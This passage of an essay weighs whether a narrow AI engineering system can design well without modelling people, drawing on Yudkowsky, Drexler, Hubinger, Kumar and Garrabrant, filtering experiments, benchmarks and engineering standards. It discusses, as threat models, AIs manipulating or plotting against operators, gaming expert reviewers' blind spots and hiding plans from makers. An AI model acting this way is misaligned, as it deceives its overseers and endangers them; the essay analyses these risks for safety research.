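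Ngo asked about a planner that receives a description of a situation it is not in and writes a plan for it. He suggested that this differed from an agent pursuing goals in its own situation. Yudkowsky accepted that such a planner was a coherent idea and might be noticeably less dangerous, though still dangerous. But he said that if someone gave it a description of the actual world, it would become the dangerous kind of system without any change inside it.

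Nate Soares, who was moderating, expected some readers to object that the planner would only describe plans, not carry them out. Yudkowsky called this a real but small difference, since a single line of code could connect the plans to the world. He also did not think it would help to have people pass the output along. If an AI designs a dangerous molecule, it makes no obvious difference whether the AI sends the sequence to a laboratory itself or a person retypes it into an email.

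Ngo then wondered whether training could get such a system to spend 99 percent of its time on the problem and 1 percent on manipulating the people who would carry out the plan. Yudkowsky answered that a system that designs nanosystems and spends 1 percent of its time thinking about how to kill its operators is lethal. He said the share would have to be so small that the system never completed such a thought.

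This argument is strong for a planner that already has an accurate model of the whole world. The bracket designer's search would be equally powerful on any problem, but its first function predicts only what happens to walls and screws. To apply the search to people, someone would have to supply a function that predicts what people do, and a good one would amount to much of a strategic world model. The argument from search therefore leaves claim 4 open. If the task never requires that function, the builders can try to leave it out, and the outcome then depends on whether the system can learn it anyway.

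### Outcomes and obstacles

Jeremy Gillen and Peter Barnett gave a reason in 2024 to expect that knowing the use would bring back general capability. They considered AI that could dramatically speed up new science, on projects the size of the Manhattan Project or a cure for cancer. People can specify such a task only by its outcome, because nobody knows the steps in advance. The AI must also reach that outcome despite many new and varied obstacles. Gillen and Barnett conclude that its behaviour will be well described as choosing actions to bring about the outcome.

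They add that a system doing new science must learn facts and skills as it works, so its abilities change after its builders have finished testing it. Training that rewards outward behaviour also leaves many goals possible, since different goals can produce the same behaviour in every test. None of this requires superintelligence. They claim that current methods are unlikely to produce a safe system, not that one is impossible in principle.

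A critic answered that a chess AI searching for strong moves isn't dangerous as long as its search stays inside the game, and that it need not resist being turned off. The critic argued that research could work the same way if people selected the AI's outputs for their scientific value without considering their effects on the world, but conceded that people would have to design the evaluation carefully. The reply was that the hard part is getting a system capable of science to optimise only inside its safe domain.

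For engineering, the answer depends on how completely someone has written down K. Finding the stiffest bracket under fixed loads, in a fixed simulation, is very similar to playing chess. The similarity ends where the simulation stops matching the world, as when the plaster turns out to be damp or the supplier stops making the alloy. The work can stay chess-like if people then correct K and run the solver again. But if they tell the solver to get the bracket up regardless, they have given it an outcome to achieve and left it to deal with the obstacles. Few people would do this for a bracket, but they might well do it for a project that no human team understands well enough to correct.

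People also disagree about how far a system would go once it could learn freely. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI risk, said Yudkowsky believed in a "pit of generality", where an AI that gets close enough to the edge is bound to improve catastrophically. In their written exchange, Yudkowsky said this was very probably true of an AI that gets high enough, which he put not very far above the human level, unless its makers have found a way to keep it correctable. If he is right, a narrow engineer must work below that level, and he told Ngo that a pivotal act requires being noticeably better than humans at nanoengineering.

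### The Riemann hypothesis

AI has since proved the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about how the prime numbers are distributed that had been unproven since 1859. A commenter cited the proof against Gillen and Barnett, who had listed Fermat's Last Theorem among their examples of large-scale new science. The commenter wrote that, as far as anyone could tell, the AIs involved were well behaved and attempted nothing like a takeover.

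The proof is good evidence against the broad claim that any AI capable of historic discoveries will turn on its operators. It is weaker evidence about narrow engineering, partly because the task was theorem proving, which Yudkowsky had set apart in 2021 as the easier case. He said that even a prover would need some outer framework to direct its search, but that the framework might be powerful enough without being able to reflect on itself. His example was a theorem only mildly beyond human reach. The Riemann hypothesis was probably harder than that, so the result goes somewhat past what he had allowed. The task still has none of the features that made him rank science and engineering higher, and the problem is completely specified.

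The proof probably came from general-purpose models like the strongest AI systems of late 2026, which also write software and answer questions about history and people. If so, it shows that a system with broad knowledge can do extraordinary technical work without misusing that knowledge, at least on a task that gave it little reason to. That counts somewhat against claim 5, but it doesn't show that builders can get such work from a system without broad knowledge. A prover trained only on mathematics would have been better evidence for the plan, but would still have left open what happens when the object has to survive in the outside world.

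### "Without thinking about minds"

Yudkowsky himself has recommended something close to a narrow engineer. The subject came up under a forum post by Drexler, after Yudkowsky asked what anyone could do with relatively weak AI systems to stop stronger ones from destroying the world six months later. Drexler answered, in *All of Eric Drexler's Comments + Replies*, that "weak" systems (the quotation marks are his) could still excel at engineering design, strategic planning, and exercises in which one team attacks what another defends. He wanted to use them to build strong physical defences before any attacker appeared.

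Yudkowsky thought people would be safer, though still probably doomed, with a single AI that thinks only about nanotechnology and its one application. It should not think about AI design, its programmers or any other minds. If it ever did, an alarm should go off and its makers should shut down the whole project, because if they only stopped that train of thought and carried on, a later one would eventually escape detection. He objected to using a group of AIs that watch each other for deception because they have to think about minds and deception to do it.

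Another commenter doubted that this was possible, suggested that people might be unable to design the technologies for a pivotal act "without thinking about minds", and asked how anyone knew otherwise. The commenter also asked whether this kind of nanotechnology was physically possible, and Yudkowsky answered only that question. He argued from physics and from living cells that machines held together by strong covalent bonds could be to bacteria as airplanes are to birds. The commenter then accepted that a machine that blindly copies itself seems possible, but said that building one that specifically seeks out computer chips could be a very different challenge.

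The person who argued hardest that narrowness gives little protection also believes claim 4 is false for at least one task. He thinks the AI could do this task without thinking about people, and that the danger comes from what it could learn to think about. But he won't say what the task is, so nobody else can check whether a designer would need to know about people to do it. Others can test the claim only on tasks that people can name.

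### Five tasks compared

A solver can need a fact about people without being able to plan around them. Suppose it has to find the cheapest design for an ordinary bracket that can resist a load L. If L is the 2,350 newtons that an 80 kg adult puts on the screw, it reflects a fact about people, but it is the same for every design the solver considers. The solver can therefore treat L as a constant and needs no information about what an adult is.

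Now suppose the bracket holds a security camera. A thief's response depends on the design x, so we can write it as t(x), and the solver must find an x that still works after the thief has responded. If someone supplies t as a rule about which screws thieves undo, the solver can apply it to each drawing as it applies the lever rule. It needs to understand thieves only if it has to work out t itself.

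With a strategic world model, t would also cover governments, companies and the system's own operators, and x would include moves by the system itself. A solver can therefore go quite far up the levels of context before it needs such a model. The grades below are judgements, and a good engineer might raise or lower some of them by one.

| Task | Highest level of context needed | Planning around people |
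|---|---|---|
| Wall bracket | Misuse | None, given a load figure |
| Hypersonic airframe | Users and maintainers, if someone else sets the flight path | None, unless the solver chooses how to evade interceptors |
| Chip layout | Physical conditions; adversaries if the chip holds secret keys | Little, given a list of known attacks |
| City transit system | Wider effects on the world | Predicting crowds, but no opponents |
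| Machine that acts on chosen targets in the open world | The client's purpose | Extensive, if owners have time to respond |

Hypersonic vehicles fly at more than about five times the speed of sound, and the airframe designer's hardest problems are heat and weight. Air that comes to rest against the nose heats up to about T(1 + 0.2M²), where T is the temperature of the surrounding air in kelvin and M is the speed as a multiple of the speed of sound. In air at 220 kelvin, that gives 1,320 kelvin at Mach 5 and nearly 2,400 at Mach 7, although the formula overstates the temperature somewhat at higher speeds. The designer therefore has to know the speed, the altitude, how long the flight lasts and, if the vehicle will fly again, who inspects the nose and how often. A military planner can turn the risk that an enemy may try to shoot the vehicle down into a requirement to survive turns of a certain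 sharpness, which the designer treats as one more load.

A chip layout program places millions of components so that the wires are short, the signals arrive on time and no spot gets too hot. Its inputs must include temperatures, voltages and which parts will be busy at once. If the chip holds secret keys, the design must also account for attackers, who can sometimes work out a key by measuring how much power the chip draws. Engineers can already list many such attacks. The finished chip may affect the world far more than a bracket does, particularly if it speeds up AI, but the program doesn't need that information to shorten the wires.

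**The transit system.** Kumar and Garrabrant's example reaches the highest level because the design changes the city it serves. A new station makes nearby land more valuable, people build homes there, and trains fill up where they used to be empty. The solver must predict these responses to choose the route, so it needs some version of t(x). A statistical estimate may be enough, such as how many commuters switch to the train when it saves them five minutes. Apart from a few fare dodgers, riders are not trying to defeat the railway, and the solver makes no moves of its own. The client can still be responsible for persuading the city council to fund the system.

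Yudkowsky's GPU-melting nanosystems are the clearest example of a machine that operates in the open world. He says in the MIRI essay that this complicated environment would make them needlessly difficult to align. The instruction "melt all GPUs" does not settle whether to melt a GPU that a hospital scanner depends on, or a chip that trains AI equally well but goes by another name. Someone who knows that the purpose is to stop dangerous AI would probably spare the scanner and melt the other chip. Owners who learn of the plan can also bury their chips, shield them or leave decoys, so a rule that used to identify chips may stop working.

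Builders of a machine meant to burn all the GPUs could reduce its need to anticipate people's responses by making it fast enough to finish before any owner heard of it. People could also decide beforehand what it should do about hospital scanners and similar cases, as far as they can think of them. But the machine would get little chance to practise. Yudkowsky notes that nobody gets a thousand failed attempts at burning all the GPUs, because people would notice. The machine would have to do well in conditions very different from those of its training, and he expects that kind of ability to spread beyond engineering.

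Pivotal acts that involve no decisive engineering can demand even more understanding of people. Ngo had mentioned two. One was to monitor every potential AI project closely enough that the United States and China could work together without either fearing that the other was secretly racing ahead. The other was to produce arguments or demonstrations of the danger that would scare the main decision-makers into slowing progress. An AI that helped with the monitoring would have to anticipate how states might cheat, and one that wrote the arguments would have to know what would persuade those decision-makers.

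## The view that a solver can work from the specification alone

Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, proposed dividing the work among several programs, each with a small part of the knowledge. The programs that design things have no contact with the client. Critics of the narrow engineering AI usually imagine instead a single system that must learn whatever the job requires. In Drexler's arrangement, some part of the system has to take account of how people will use the bracket, but the solver doesn't, so claim 3 is false of the programs that do the hardest technical work.

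### Separating learning from knowledge

Drexler deliberately started from a difficult situation in which AI systems can improve other AI systems, nobody understands how they work inside, commercial pressure guarantees that people will use them, and nobody knows how to control an agent far more intelligent than people. He wanted to get useful engineering out of such systems anyway, by separating a system's ability to learn from what it has learned. Human infants, for example, can learn any language but don't yet know one.

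The first step is distillation, which uses minimum description length (MDL), a measure of how compactly something can be written down. Developers have an AI rewrite an AI, as they would to make it smarter, but ask for the smallest program that can still pass a broad range of tests after being taught. A Chinese dictionary takes up a lot of space, and a program that can learn Chinese from lessons doesn't need to contain one. Shrinking the program should therefore remove vocabulary, history and most of chemistry, and leave something close to mathematics, logic and general methods of learning. Drexler expects it to remove plans too, because a specific plan for acting on the outside world has to contain many facts about that world.

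An AI that opposed its makers might hide a plan inside a part that the tests require. Drexler answers that the rewriting system could replace that part with a new, compact one without understanding the original, and that developers can return to a version saved before any trouble began. Both answers need a trustworthy AI to do the rewriting, so the method has to start early. Drexler assumes that AI will be able to improve AI before it becomes dangerous, or that developers can arrange for this.

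The developers then control everything they teach the small learner. Drexler calls this knowledge metering. It works best for facts that could have been otherwise, because a learner can't deduce them from unrelated knowledge. For example, it can't work out the vocabulary of Chicomuceltec, a Mayan language, by thinking about aerodynamics.

Different copies of the learner take different courses and become specialists. One of Drexler's examples is a superhuman system that designs hypersonic aircraft, handling the structural, mechanical, thermal and aerodynamic problems together. He thinks that keeping language, politics and geophysics out of its education "may require attention, but need not always be difficult". After the course, the developers can shrink the specialist again, so that it keeps only what it needs for its tasks and loses the ability to learn.

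The specialist must also start every task from the same saved state, so it cannot build up a picture of the world from clues in successive tasks. Tasks and results must pass through fixed formats, such as mathematical expressions or physical specifications, which leave no room for conversation.

### Who fills the gaps

A client who wants a bracket doesn't write in such a format, so Drexler's appendix on engineering systems puts an interface between people and the specialists. In its outer part, a "chat-and-sketch-bot" discusses the job with the user in words and drawings. It draws on the language of one engineering field and the user's own language and preference settings to turn the conversation into annotated diagrams and tables of performance criteria. A specification generator converts these into a formal, "essentially physical" description of the task. A third program translates in the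 other direction, and can show the user which requirements the generator has flagged as ambiguous, inconsistent or impossible to meet.

Behind the interface, design generators propose candidates, and evaluators score them using a simulation server. A curator saves the best new designs in a catalogue for later tasks.

Drexler writes that the interface "plays no role in engineering tasks *per se*". That is right about the calculations, but the finished design still depends heavily on the interface. Here is how the system would settle some of the gaps in "holds 20 kg":

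| Gap | What settles it | Knowledge required |
|---|---|---|
| How far from the wall the load sits | The specification generator flags it and the client answers | That every force acts at some point |
| Steel or aluminium | The client's preference settings or table of criteria | What the client will pay to save weight |
| Thickness at the bend of the arm | The design generators and evaluators | Mechanics |
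| Rain | The chat-and-sketch-bot, if it raises the subject | That people put brackets outdoors, where steel rusts |
| Children who swing on the arm | The chat-and-sketch-bot, if it raises the subject | Something about homes and children |

The specification generator can detect the first gap because its format treats a force without a point of action as an incomplete entry. It can't detect the missing rain that way unless the format also requires an entry for weather. Omitting weather doesn't make a brief ambiguous or inconsistent, and many designs satisfy such a brief. To raise the subject, a program would already have to associate brackets with gardens, and Drexler doesn't say which program should. The chat-and-sketch-bot is the natural choice, but it would then need information about the first three levels of context, from physical conditions to misuse, as well as an engineering vocabulary.

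If the interface misses a gap in the specification, the search fills it by accident. An evaluator that rewards low weight and doesn't test for rust will give its highest score to the thinnest steel that holds 20 kg, and a better search will get closer to that limit. A missing criterion can therefore do more harm when the engineering specialists are more capable.

The division still helps with safety, because no single program both has information about children and can design a hypersonic aircraft. But Drexler says that these techniques alone cannot ensure safety, because someone could combine specialized programs into a dangerous system. He also says that circuit design and strategic planning lie on one continuum of reasoning from ends to means.

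### Broad knowledge for a bounded task

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, relied less on the system's ignorance. He gave the example of an ideal machine translator, which would have to know about sport, chemistry and human motives but would only turn one string of text into another. Google's translation system needed no formal definition of translation, because tens of millions of sentence pairs and a way of scoring the output defined the task well enough. He expected broad knowledge to be harmless in itself for many other tasks, including engineering urban transport systems, though he left open how many tasks work like translation.

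The 2019 report also describes a design system with a similar interface and the same cycle of proposing and testing, but its core scores designs against constraints that include "tacit and general" ones. To find out what clients leave unsaid, the system can use models that predict what people approve of. AI could learn these models from news, fiction, law and other records of how people react to each other's actions. With such a model, the system would include standard features by default and drop options with side effects that people would plainly object to. For example, a system designing a steel bracket might rustproof it without being asked.

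This would fill some of the gaps that the earlier system could miss, but it would use knowledge of people to do so. The 2015 proposal denies claim 3 for the engineering specialists. The 2019 proposal partly concedes claim 3 and relies more on denying claim 5, that a system with such knowledge is no longer safely narrow.

Drexler adds that predicting whether people would approve of an event is different from predicting the event. A model could rate the theft of a camera as bad without being able to predict how a thief would steal it, so it would fall well short of a strategic world model. The two abilities may be hard to separate in training, since the novels and court records that show what people approve of also describe how thieves work.

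### Work that does not divide neatly

Richard Ngo objected to Drexler's ideas in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), arguing that many complex tasks don't split into separable parts. To write the essay, for example, he had to keep his whole impression of those ideas in mind, revise it as he went, and draw on broad background knowledge. He could not see how one service could understand the ideas while another wrote the essay. He accepted that a powerful AI might consist of modules, but not that people would have to specify or even understand what each module does. Systems that learned their own internal divisions were already outperforming systems that followed human plans.

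Something also has to combine the modules for each new job, and Ngo expected this to require a broad understanding of the world. He thought Drexler faced a dilemma, because more powerful services are harder to make safe individually, while weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a single general system.

Engineering suits Drexler's approach better than essay writing does. Firms already divide a product into subsystems and the work into specialties such as optics, structures and electronics, and Drexler proposed to copy them. But the specialists' choices affect each other. If the structures specialist makes the bracket's arm from hollow tube, the coordinator has to know enough to ask the corrosion specialist about water trapped inside. The Director of Naval Construction had the same job on the Admiralty's battleship. The coordinator can manage a bracket with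 knowledge of materials and weather, but a transit system would require much more of the broad understanding that Ngo had in mind, because the fares, the timetable and the station exits all affect the same crowds.

### An engineer that never thinks about people

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, describes a simpler plan he calls STEM AI. Developers train a single model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They use transparency tools, which examine a model's internal workings, to check that it isn't thinking about anything else. He suggests it might solve problems in protein folding and nanotechnology, and thinks the economic benefits could easily exceed those of any other advanced AI.

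Hubinger also points out weaknesses. The best possible solver of such problems would probably pursue goals that are useful for almost any purpose and conflict with people's interests, so the approach is safe only if training never produces that solver. A model that thinks only about its own subject could still build a second model that thinks about other things. A STEM AI also can't help align later AI systems, because that work involves thinking about people, so it might make dangerous AI easier to build without making safe AI more likely. Hubinger doesn't discuss who would turn a wish for nanotechnology into an abstract problem, but whoever does has to fill the gaps in the specification that depend on how the technology will be used.

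Hubinger cites *Thoughts on Human Models*, by Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant, for the reasons to avoid modelling people. In their transit example, experts test the AI on data from a made-up city and then from stranger cities, and each time it returns a sensible-looking design with supporting arguments and figures. The experts' approval is weaker evidence if the AI has a model of people.

Suppose, for illustration, that one candidate design in ten is good and the experts approve every good one. If they also approve 2 percent of the bad ones, the probability that an approved design is good is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.02), or about 85 percent. An AI that knew the experts' blind spots might win approval for half of its bad designs. The probability would then fall to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5), or about 18 percent, even though the experts were just as careful.

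Kumar and Garrabrant compare an AI with a model of people to a student who studies past tests instead of the subject. They admit that leaving out the model does not remove the problem entirely, because testers who keep rejecting designs and adjusting the system will gradually select for designs that fool them. They think this pressure is weaker because it acts only between versions, while a system that models people can be drawn towards seeking approval during every design task. By their standard, the weak point in Drexler's engineering firm is the interface, which has information about its user and also presents the designs for approval.

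They give two other reasons. If a programming error reverses a system's objective, the result is probably less terrible when the objective concerns puzzles than when it concerns what people value. A sufficiently detailed model of a person might also be able to suffer.

The essay concedes that this approach has drawbacks. Solving tasks unrelated to people, however well, does not by itself produce a good future, because someone still has to use the solutions. Modelling people may be the best way to perform well at some tasks, even ones with a perfectly clear specification. People, or systems that do not model people, would also have to turn each useful task into a well-specified one.

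### Counting what the client wants

An AI safety researcher replied to the essay that these drawbacks are too great. The researcher measured information in bits, where each bit halves the set of behaviours an AI could have. The most useful systems will obtain and correctly interpret the most bits about what people want. But a system with a good idea of what people want understands people well, whether or not anyone gave it an explicit model of them. A system without that understanding would hit a limit on its performance, and its developers would lose out to competitors who didn't accept that limit.

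The researcher saw few ways around this, such as very strong global coordination or a single developer getting far enough ahead to carry out a pivotal act. Even then, the AI would have to help without considering how human society would respond to anything it did. People would have to come up with the plan, and the AI could contribute only particular abilities, such as a powerful new technology. MIRI wanted nearly this arrangement. The researcher thought it would be particularly difficult to achieve, but admitted having no strong argument beyond intuition.

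The counting argument also leaves out who supplies the bits. A complete workshop drawing contains thousands of bits about what the client wants, and a milling machine can follow it without a model of anyone. The researcher allowed that tools working from formal specifications might be an exception, but expected them to be of limited use. In a later conversation with Garrabrant, the researcher agreed that it was worth steering AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing. They still disagreed, largely about oversight. The researcher wanted people to oversee how an AI thinks, and an AI under such oversight is likely to learn about its overseers.

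### What a specification gives away

The information that specifies what to build may also indicate who wants it and why. Drexler acknowledged that tasks in some fields carry significant information about seemingly unrelated parts of the outside world. This information can be measured with Bayes' rule, by which learning a requirement multiplies the odds of one use over another by the requirement's probability under the first use divided by its probability under the second.

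Suppose a client orders a sealed metal housing for a small computer. Only two uses are possible, a weather station and a missile launcher on the deck of a warship, and 99 of every 100 such orders are for weather stations. The specification gives a temperature range of −40 to 71 °C. It requires the housing to survive a salt-fog test, in which a chamber fills with salty mist, and it names a round, threaded connector of a military type. With invented probabilities, the calculation goes like this:

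| Requirement | Probability for a warship | Probability for a weather station | Ratio | New odds, warship to weather station | Chance of a warship |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| −40 to 71 °C | 0.40 | 0.10 | 4 | 4 to 99 | 4% |
| Salt-fog test | 0.95 | 0.05 | 19 | 76 to 99 | 43% |
| Military connector | 0.60 | 0.02 | 30 | 2,280 to 99 | 96% |

Not one of the three requirements mentions a ship or a weapon, yet together they turn a 1 percent chance into 96 percent.

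Multiplying the ratios assumes that the requirements are independent for a given use, which probably exaggerates the effect. Weather stations that need a salt-fog test are mostly near the sea, and their owners may well want a rugged connector too. If one in five of those stations has the military connector, the last ratio drops from 30 to 3 and the chance of a warship falls to about 70 percent.

The client could hide the use by ordering salt-fog protection for every housing, but then inland weather stations would cost more than they need to. A requirement reveals nothing about the use only if it is equally probable whatever the use is, and such a requirement can't adapt a design to its use. If weather stations and warships need different housings, and the solver sees only the specification, the two specifications have to differ. A specification therefore reveals something about the use whenever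 the use matters to the design.

How much the solver can learn from the difference depends on what it already knows. The probabilities in the table came from someone who knows what a warship is. A specialist that has studied only heat and materials could infer that this housing will be somewhere salty. If it saw many orders, it might notice that salt-fog tests often go with requirements for shock resistance, and conclude that orders come in two types. It couldn't work out that one type comes from navies, because it has never learned what a navy is.

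Drexler's restarts would prevent the solver from noticing even the two types, as long as it saw one order at a time. His catalogue might let some of the information back in, because it carries designs from one task to the next and those designs reflect what clients ordered. He proposes to store them in a compact, general form, which would remove some of the detail. But he warns that when a system receives samples of informal knowledge about the world, how much it can infer may be "extraordinarily hard to judge".

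### Withholding knowledge from a model

Experiments on language models have since tested parts of this, including inference. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes earlier work in which researchers fine-tuned models (trained them further) on examples that each gave only partial information about a concept, too little to identify it. The models still worked out the concept and applied it to quite different tasks. In *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o first learned facts about fictitious chatbots and could then infer which of them had produced sample outputs in its later training data. The smaller GPT-4o mini showed no sign of this ability.

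These models could combine scattered hints, as in the warship example, but they all had broad training and could connect the hints to what they already knew. The experiments don't show how much a specialist whose training was deliberately limited would infer.

Other experiments tested whether developers can keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data. The resulting models lacked this knowledge, and further training did not easily restore it. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that the filtered models, which had 6.9 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), still resisted relearning it after 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of threat-related data.

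In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) alternated ordinary training on filtered text with steps that pushed the model away from medical knowledge. At one billion parameters, bringing this model up to the level of an unfiltered one took over 20 times as much medical text as it did after filtering alone.

Filtering training data has limits. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that early language models sometimes gained knowledge that seemed absent from their training data. Unwanted passages also appear in otherwise harmless documents, so a filter that deletes whole documents loses good material. *Deep Ignorance* adds that filtering seems to durably prevent models from acquiring scientific knowledge, but not from behaviour such as toxicity or compliance with harmful requests.

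A bigger problem with using this evidence for a narrow engineer is that the experiments removed a technical subject from models with otherwise broad training, while the plan calls for a model that keeps the technical subjects and lacks knowledge of people. Text about pathogens is fairly easy to pick out, but almost everything people write reveals something about people. Kumar and Garrabrant suggested training in virtual environments for much the same reason. A specialist that learned only from simulations and tables of material properties might know nothing about people. One that also learned from engineers' accident reports, warranty claims and cost estimates would know a fair amount, but those documents also contain much of what engineers know about how artifacts are used.

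### Engineering systems in 2026

The systems researchers tested on broad engineering design tasks in 2025 and 2026 were general language models, often equipped with engineering software. *Toward Engineering AGI* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced EngDesign, a benchmark of 101 design tasks in nine fields. It checks designs by running programs, often simulations, because a task such as regulating the temperature of a stirred tank has infinitely many correct answers. The best model, OpenAI's o3, passed 34 percent of the time. On a subset of 71 tasks where it could see its test results and try again, o3 reached almost 60 percent after ten rounds. No model passed any of the analog circuit tasks.

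Guo and colleagues also sorted three models' failures by cause. Missing engineering knowledge and violations of stated constraints made up roughly 55 to 67 percent. They had no category for misjudging how the artifact would be used, and the way they built the benchmark made such errors unlikely. An AI model screened each draft task for missing or unclear details, the contributor supplied them, and reviewers then required a complete, self-contained description. The scores therefore measure how well a model works from a specification after other people have filled many of its gaps.

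Answering questions about engineering turned out to be much easier than designing things. *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark* (2026) found leading models close to expert level on questions from nine engineering fields. In the same year, general models did less well on three sets of design and software tasks:

| Benchmark | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *SciDesignBench* (2026) | Working back from desired properties to a design, in 14 fields | No company's models led across all fields |
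| *Frontier-Eng* (2026) | Improving designs in 47 tasks, with feedback from simulators | GPT-5.4 was the most robust of eight models, but all found it hard |
| Gao, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *EngiWorld* | Operating 26 professional engineering programs | The best of seven models scored 44.7 out of 100 |

In the last of these, only 3.6 percent of runs succeeded when the task required several programs to work together. Stronger models have come out since Gao and colleagues ran their tests, so the scores probably understate what AI could do by December 2026.

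Researchers have also improved results by changing the software around a general model. *Grounding LLMs in Scientific Discovery via Embodied Actions* (2026) connected a model to the simulation software MATLAB and tested it on 92 EngDesign problems. In *Self-Improvement Memory Enables Continual Recursive Self-Improvement*, Yu, Xia and colleagues (2026) left the model unchanged and had an AI rewrite the software that manages the model's tools and instructions. That AI kept a record of which changes had worked on EngDesign and why. With the record, the system's final score on Frontier-Eng was 4.35 points higher than with the next-best method.

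None of these benchmark results includes the kind of specialist Drexler describes, so they don't show that good design requires broad knowledge. Developers already had general models, and adapting one is presumably cheaper than training a separate specialist for every field. General models still leave much of the work to narrow programs, which they call on to run simulations.

In 2015, Drexler proposed keeping knowledge of the user in the interface and away from the powerful design specialists. The usual layout in 2026 is nearly the reverse, because the model that proposes the designs is the part that contains knowledge about people, and narrow tools check its work. Such a model probably has enough information to account for rain and children when it designs a bracket, but a benchmark with complete specifications can't measure whether it would.

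## The view that standards and conventions can carry the context

On this middle view, good design does depend on facts about use, but earlier engineers gathered many of those facts and stored them in standards, codes and customary figures. Much of the domain knowledge K in Zave and Jackson's formula can therefore come from these existing sources. For example, a solver that has studied only mechanics won't think of rain, but it can follow a rule that outdoor steel gets a zinc coating of a certain thickness. Engineers had to see a lot of steel rust before they could write that rule, but the solver only has to look it up.

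On this view, claims 1 and 2 are true, but claim 3, that the solver must work out the facts itself, is false. Drexler also denies claim 3, but his engineering specialists depend on an interface that asks the client good questions. A solver with access to standards could fill many gaps even if the client never answers. Much ordinary engineering already works this way. For example, few people who specify a standard screw thread could explain why its sides slope at 60 degrees.

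### Tolerances from a table

Every dimension on a drawing needs a tolerance, and even a simple part may have dozens of dimensions. ISO's *General tolerances* (ISO 2768-1, 1989) let designers set most of those tolerances with one short note. Writing "ISO 2768-m" near the title block gave every dimension without its own tolerance the value listed in the standard's table for the medium class.

Suppose the bracket's wall plate is 100 mm wide. These are the permitted deviations, with a test of whether the plate will slide into a channel exactly 100.5 mm wide:

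| Class | Permitted deviation | Widest acceptable plate | Always fits the channel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | ±0.15 mm | 100.15 mm | Yes |
| Medium | ±0.3 mm | 100.3 mm | Yes |
| Coarse | ±0.8 mm | 100.8 mm | No |

The coarse class will do if the plate goes on an open wall, but the designer needs medium or fine if it goes in the channel. The designer can't tell from the table which class to use, because the table contains nothing about channels.

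ISO's general tolerances mostly record knowledge about machine shops and contain little about how a part will be used. The values correspond to what ISO calls "customary workshop accuracy", the precision that a workshop achieves without special effort. In ISO's example, a workshop of medium accuracy will keep a part 35 mm in diameter within 0.3 mm anyway, so allowing 1 mm saves no money.

The designer still benefits, because they only have to know that the part will work with at least the variation in the table, not work out how much each dimension may vary. For the bracket, the designer can often determine this from mechanics. The screw sits 100 mm above the plate's lower edge, so an error of 0.8 mm in that height changes the pull on the screw by less than 1 percent.

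Under the 1989 edition, inspectors also had to know what a part was for. ISO wanted them to reject a part for exceeding a general tolerance only if the error impaired its function.

ISO's *Geometrical product specifications (GPS)* (2026), numbered ISO 2768, replaced the 1989 edition on 9 November 2026. The new edition covers angles and sizes, such as the plate's width, but not distances, such as the height of the screw hole above the plate's edge. A designer who cites only the new edition therefore leaves that height without a tolerance.

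In the final draft, ISO removed the rule about rejecting parts but kept the old limits, although it admitted that they no longer represented the state of the art in industry. Many companies still relied on them, and some applied them to non-metallic parts, which the committee had not considered when it set the values. ISO also reminded users that limits derived from a part's function often lead to a better product than limits from the table.

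### Rules for drawing chips

Chip designers in the 1970s had a harder version of the same problem. A factory builds a chip in patterned layers, and each pattern comes out slightly too wide, too narrow or off to one side, so two wires that are separate on the drawing may touch on the chip. Each factory's engineers therefore wrote layout rules for their own process. The computer engineer Lynn Conway recalls in her memoir *Reminiscences of the VLSI Revolution* that these rule books often ran to 40 pages or more, and that only designers inside semiconductor firms could get their chips manufactured.

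In 1977, Conway was working at Xerox with Carver Mead of the California Institute of Technology. She reduced the rules to two pages by giving every length as a multiple of a single unit, λ (lambda), whose value depends on how finely a factory can print.

Lyon (1981), in *Simplified Design Rules for VLSI Layouts*, explained how the rules follow from λ. The width of a printed feature should differ from the drawing by no more than λ, and two layers should be misaligned by no more than λ. In the worst case these errors combine, and edges on different layers are 2λ out of place. The rules are therefore meant to produce a layout in which a shift of less than 2λ is not obviously fatal and a shift of less than λ does not seriously harm performance.

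Wires in the polysilicon layer, for example, must be at least 2λ wide and 2λ apart. Metal wires need 3λ for both, because the metal goes on last and has to cover the bumps left by earlier layers. Wires made by diffusing impurities into the silicon also need gaps of 3λ, because at high voltage they can conduct beyond their normal edges. A designer can follow the 3λ rules without knowing either reason. If a factory improves its machines so that λ falls from 2 micrometres to 1, the narrowest metal wire shrinks from 6 micrometres to 3, and the designer can reuse the same drawing.

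Conway describes the result as a "clean separation" between design and fabrication. The designer learns two pages of geometric rules and can ignore the chemistry. The factory promises that regions drawn as connected will stay connected and regions drawn apart will stay apart, and its staff don't need to know whether the chip will go into a toaster or a missile. In 1981, Lyon reported that people with no ties to a semiconductor company were becoming independent chip designers. Many large firms now design chips without owning a factory. The rule books have grown long again, but software checks the drawings against them.

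Simple rules waste some space on the chip because they have to work in many factories. Conway thought the waste was worth accepting while the number of components on a chip was doubling about every two years, since a designer who finished sooner could move to the next, smaller process.

The rules also leave some decisions to people who understand the circuit. Lyon describes a compact connection between layers that can have about twice the resistance of a roomier one if the layers shift by λ. The rules permit the compact version, but he advises against it where resistance matters, as in the lines that distribute power, so the designer has to know what the wire is for. Analog circuits, which depend on exact electrical properties, need stricter rules and statistics that often only a cooperative factory can provide.

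The tolerance table and the chip rules mainly record facts about how people make things, so a chip that obeys every layout rule may still be useless. These facts are easier to collect than facts about how people use things, because a workshop can measure its own accuracy and a factory can print test patterns.

### Twenty-five years of asking pilots

Airplane designers recorded facts about users in specifications. After the First World War, a pilot could report that an airplane handled well, but a designer could not turn that remark into dimensions for the tail. In *What engineers know and how they know it*, Vincenti (1990) traced how Americans established specifications between 1918 and 1943 for flying qualities, the features of an airplane's stability and control that make it safe and easy to fly.

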